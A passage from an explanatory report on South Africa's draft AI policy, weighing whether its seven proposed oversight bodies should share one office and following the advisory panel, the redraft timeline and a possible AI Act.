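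The gaps between regulators are another reason for a dedicated body. No regulator on the National AI Regulatory Forum covers health, energy, water or policing, and an AI system that diagnoses patients or controls a power grid can do more harm than most of the systems the Forum's members oversee. The government could fill these gaps by adding the health products and energy regulators to the Forum, but it would still need someone to cover the uses that no regulator handles.

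Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze proposed an independent AI institute, a single specialist body that would work alongside the Information Regulator. His proposal is much closer to the critics' position than to the draft's.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because nobody named here defended each of the seven bodies and few critics wanted to drop them all. It is harder to decide which functions need their own institution.

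### Could one office do several of these jobs?

The DCDT raised a possible compromise in section 4.6, where it suggested that the National AI Commission could house some of the other bodies. It did not say which ones. The functions differ a great deal in how well they would fit together:

| Function | Would it fit in a shared office? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating policy | Yes | It needs few staff and regular contact with the others |
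| Writing ethical guidelines | Yes, if the minister cannot dismiss the members at will | The guidelines would improve if the members saw real test results |
| Auditing and safety research | Partly | Both need the same equipment, but developers may speak less openly to researchers who work for a regulator |
| Hearing complaints | Only with an independent decision-maker | Some complaints would concern systems that the office had approved |
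| Paying compensation | No | A payment could suggest that the office's own audit had missed a fault |
| Monitoring public services | No | The office would have to audit the monitoring centre |

A shared office would save some money on administration. Suppose each of the seven bodies needs six people for management, finance, recruitment, procurement and IT. That is 42 posts, or 28% of the staff in the small version. If one team of 15 could do the same work, the government would need 27 fewer posts and save about R32 million a year. In the large version, those 27 posts would be less than 5% of the staff. Sharing is therefore most worthwhile if the bodies are small, as they probably would have been at first.

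The gain in skills would be larger. If four bodies each employed three specialists, none would have enough people to cover credit models, medical imaging, language models and computer security. A shared team of 12 could assign three people to each field. It could also move people to urgent problems, such as a hospital tool that had started giving wrong doses. Existing regulators could use the same team instead of bidding against one another for staff.

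A shared office could mean one set of documents and one contact person for a small company, and one telephone number for someone like Naledi. These advantages depend on shared procedures, so putting seven separate reception desks in one building would not provide them.

The main danger is still that one chief executive would control both certification and complaints. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving the person who decides complaints a fixed term, a separate budget line and the right to publish findings without anyone's approval. The decision-makers would share the technical team, but each would remain responsible for their own decisions.

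A single office also carries a risk, because a leadership crisis there would disrupt audits, complaints and research together. The RAF, for example, had four leaders in less than five months. This risk is still smaller than that of opening seven institutions that each lack the staff to do their work.

The best version of this compromise would be smaller than the one the DCDT hinted at. The government could start with a shared testing team and a complaints desk, leave enforcement to existing regulators, and create a separate authority only if the team kept finding serious problems that nobody had the power to fix. The monitoring centre and the Superfund should stay outside this arrangement. This would disappoint people who want a powerful AI regulator soon, but a new regulator could not have worked soon without an Act and trained staff.

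### The panel and the redraft

The decision about which bodies to keep now lies with Malatsi and Cabinet, with advice from a panel of seven. The members, as Mzekandaba listed them in May 2026, are:

- Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, who chairs the panel;
- Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria;
- Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and the University of Cape Town;
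- Heather Irvine, a technology lawyer at Bowmans;
- Tshepo Feela of the National Planning Commission;
- Jabu Mtsweni, head of information security research at the CSIR;
- Lufuno Tshikalange, a lawyer.

The panel only advises on the policy. The department's acting deputy director-general, Jeanette Morwane, told MPs that an internal team would redraft the text after the minister had considered the panel's recommendations.

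Its terms of reference limit it to five tasks. It assesses whether the old policy positions were sound and had enough evidence. It identifies sections to revise, expand or remove, and recommends real sources to replace the invented ones. It answers specific questions from the minister. At the end, it gives an opinion on whether the new documents reflect its advice and whether any serious concerns remain.

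These terms would let the panel recommend dropping the Superfund or merging the Ethics Board with the Commission. They do not expressly include estimating what the bodies would cost, although a good review of the evidence should. Malatsi does not have to follow the panel's advice, but its final opinion could put some pressure on him if he published it, since it would be awkward to keep a body that his own experts had told him to remove.

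The panel is strong on AI research and law, but it includes nobody from a small AI company or from the Information Regulator, ICASA or the financial regulators, which would have to work with any new body. According to ITWeb, MPs also questioned how the department had chosen the members, what the panel would cost and why the department had not held a larger meeting with many interested groups. Malatsi replied that the members would be unpaid, that the department would cover only expenses such as transport and venues, and that outsiders could still contribute. An unpaid panel suits a department with little money, but people with full-time jobs elsewhere may not have time to design seven institutions.

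At the same meeting, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, disclosed that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the draft. This may explain the duplicated sentences and inconsistent names in the sections on the new bodies, though people also make such errors without AI.

Malatsi told MPs that a reasonable amount of the policy's substance "had not been widely contested" before News24 exposed the references. This is weak evidence that people accepted the seven bodies. News24 published its article only two weeks into a two-month comment period, when most organisations would still have been preparing their submissions. McLeod had questioned the institutions on the first day, and the Association for Competitive Technology opposed the Superfund in June. Malatsi was also speaking about the policy as a whole, much of which covers uncontroversial subjects such as education and internet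 access.

### A later date and little news

The Cabinet date for the new draft has slipped from November 2026 to March 2027. The text will not be published until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026).

Van Rooyen reported a month beforehand that the team working on the policy also had a deadline of 30 November. As of 4 December, neither the department nor the panel appears to have announced whether the team met it. If the draft still reached Cabinet by March, a missed deadline would matter less than the lack of an announcement, which leaves outsiders with no way to check progress until then.

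Malatsi, the department and the panel do not appear to have said publicly which of the seven bodies they want to keep. Rosman has spoken more about the effects of AI itself. In *AI will cost 'ridiculous numbers of jobs', says AI policy panel chair*, van Rooyen (2026) reports that Rosman expects very heavy job losses and does not think the policy can fully address them yet. If the government takes that forecast seriously, retraining and support for unemployed people will compete with new institutions for money. None of the seven bodies had a specific task related to jobs.

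In an early December interview for TechCentral's *TCS* (2026), Rosman also discussed the redraft and who is accountable when AI goes rogue. The Superfund was meant to address a similar question, but a government can settle accountability through clearer liability rules, without a fund.

### Would an AI Act settle it?

Members of Parliament might not wait for the revised policy before legislating. TechCentral reported that in November the committee that oversees the department discussed a dedicated AI Act without a briefing from the officials rewriting the policy, so MPs did not know whether the government still wanted a Regulatory Authority or an Ombudsperson.

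If the committee goes ahead first, it could design one set of institutions while the department designs another. The committee could avoid this by asking Malatsi to publish the panel's advice on institutions before Cabinet approves the full draft. He may resist, because ministers usually prefer to settle policy in private, but the panel's advice would help MPs even if he later rejected some of it.

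An Act could provide what the draft could not, such as a power to demand test results from companies and an ombud whose decisions bind them. Under section 73 of the Constitution, a committee of the National Assembly can introduce a bill without waiting for the minister, but only the finance minister can introduce one that creates a levy for the Superfund.

Parliament could pass an AI Act without creating any new body. The Act could give the Information Regulator, the financial regulators and the health products regulator the power to inspect AI models, and require these regulators to share a testing team. Parliament could then add an ombud or an authority by amendment once it knew how many complaints and serious failures the regulators were finding. This would be slower than creating all the bodies at once, but closing a public body that turns out to be unnecessary is much harder than waiting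 a few years to open it.
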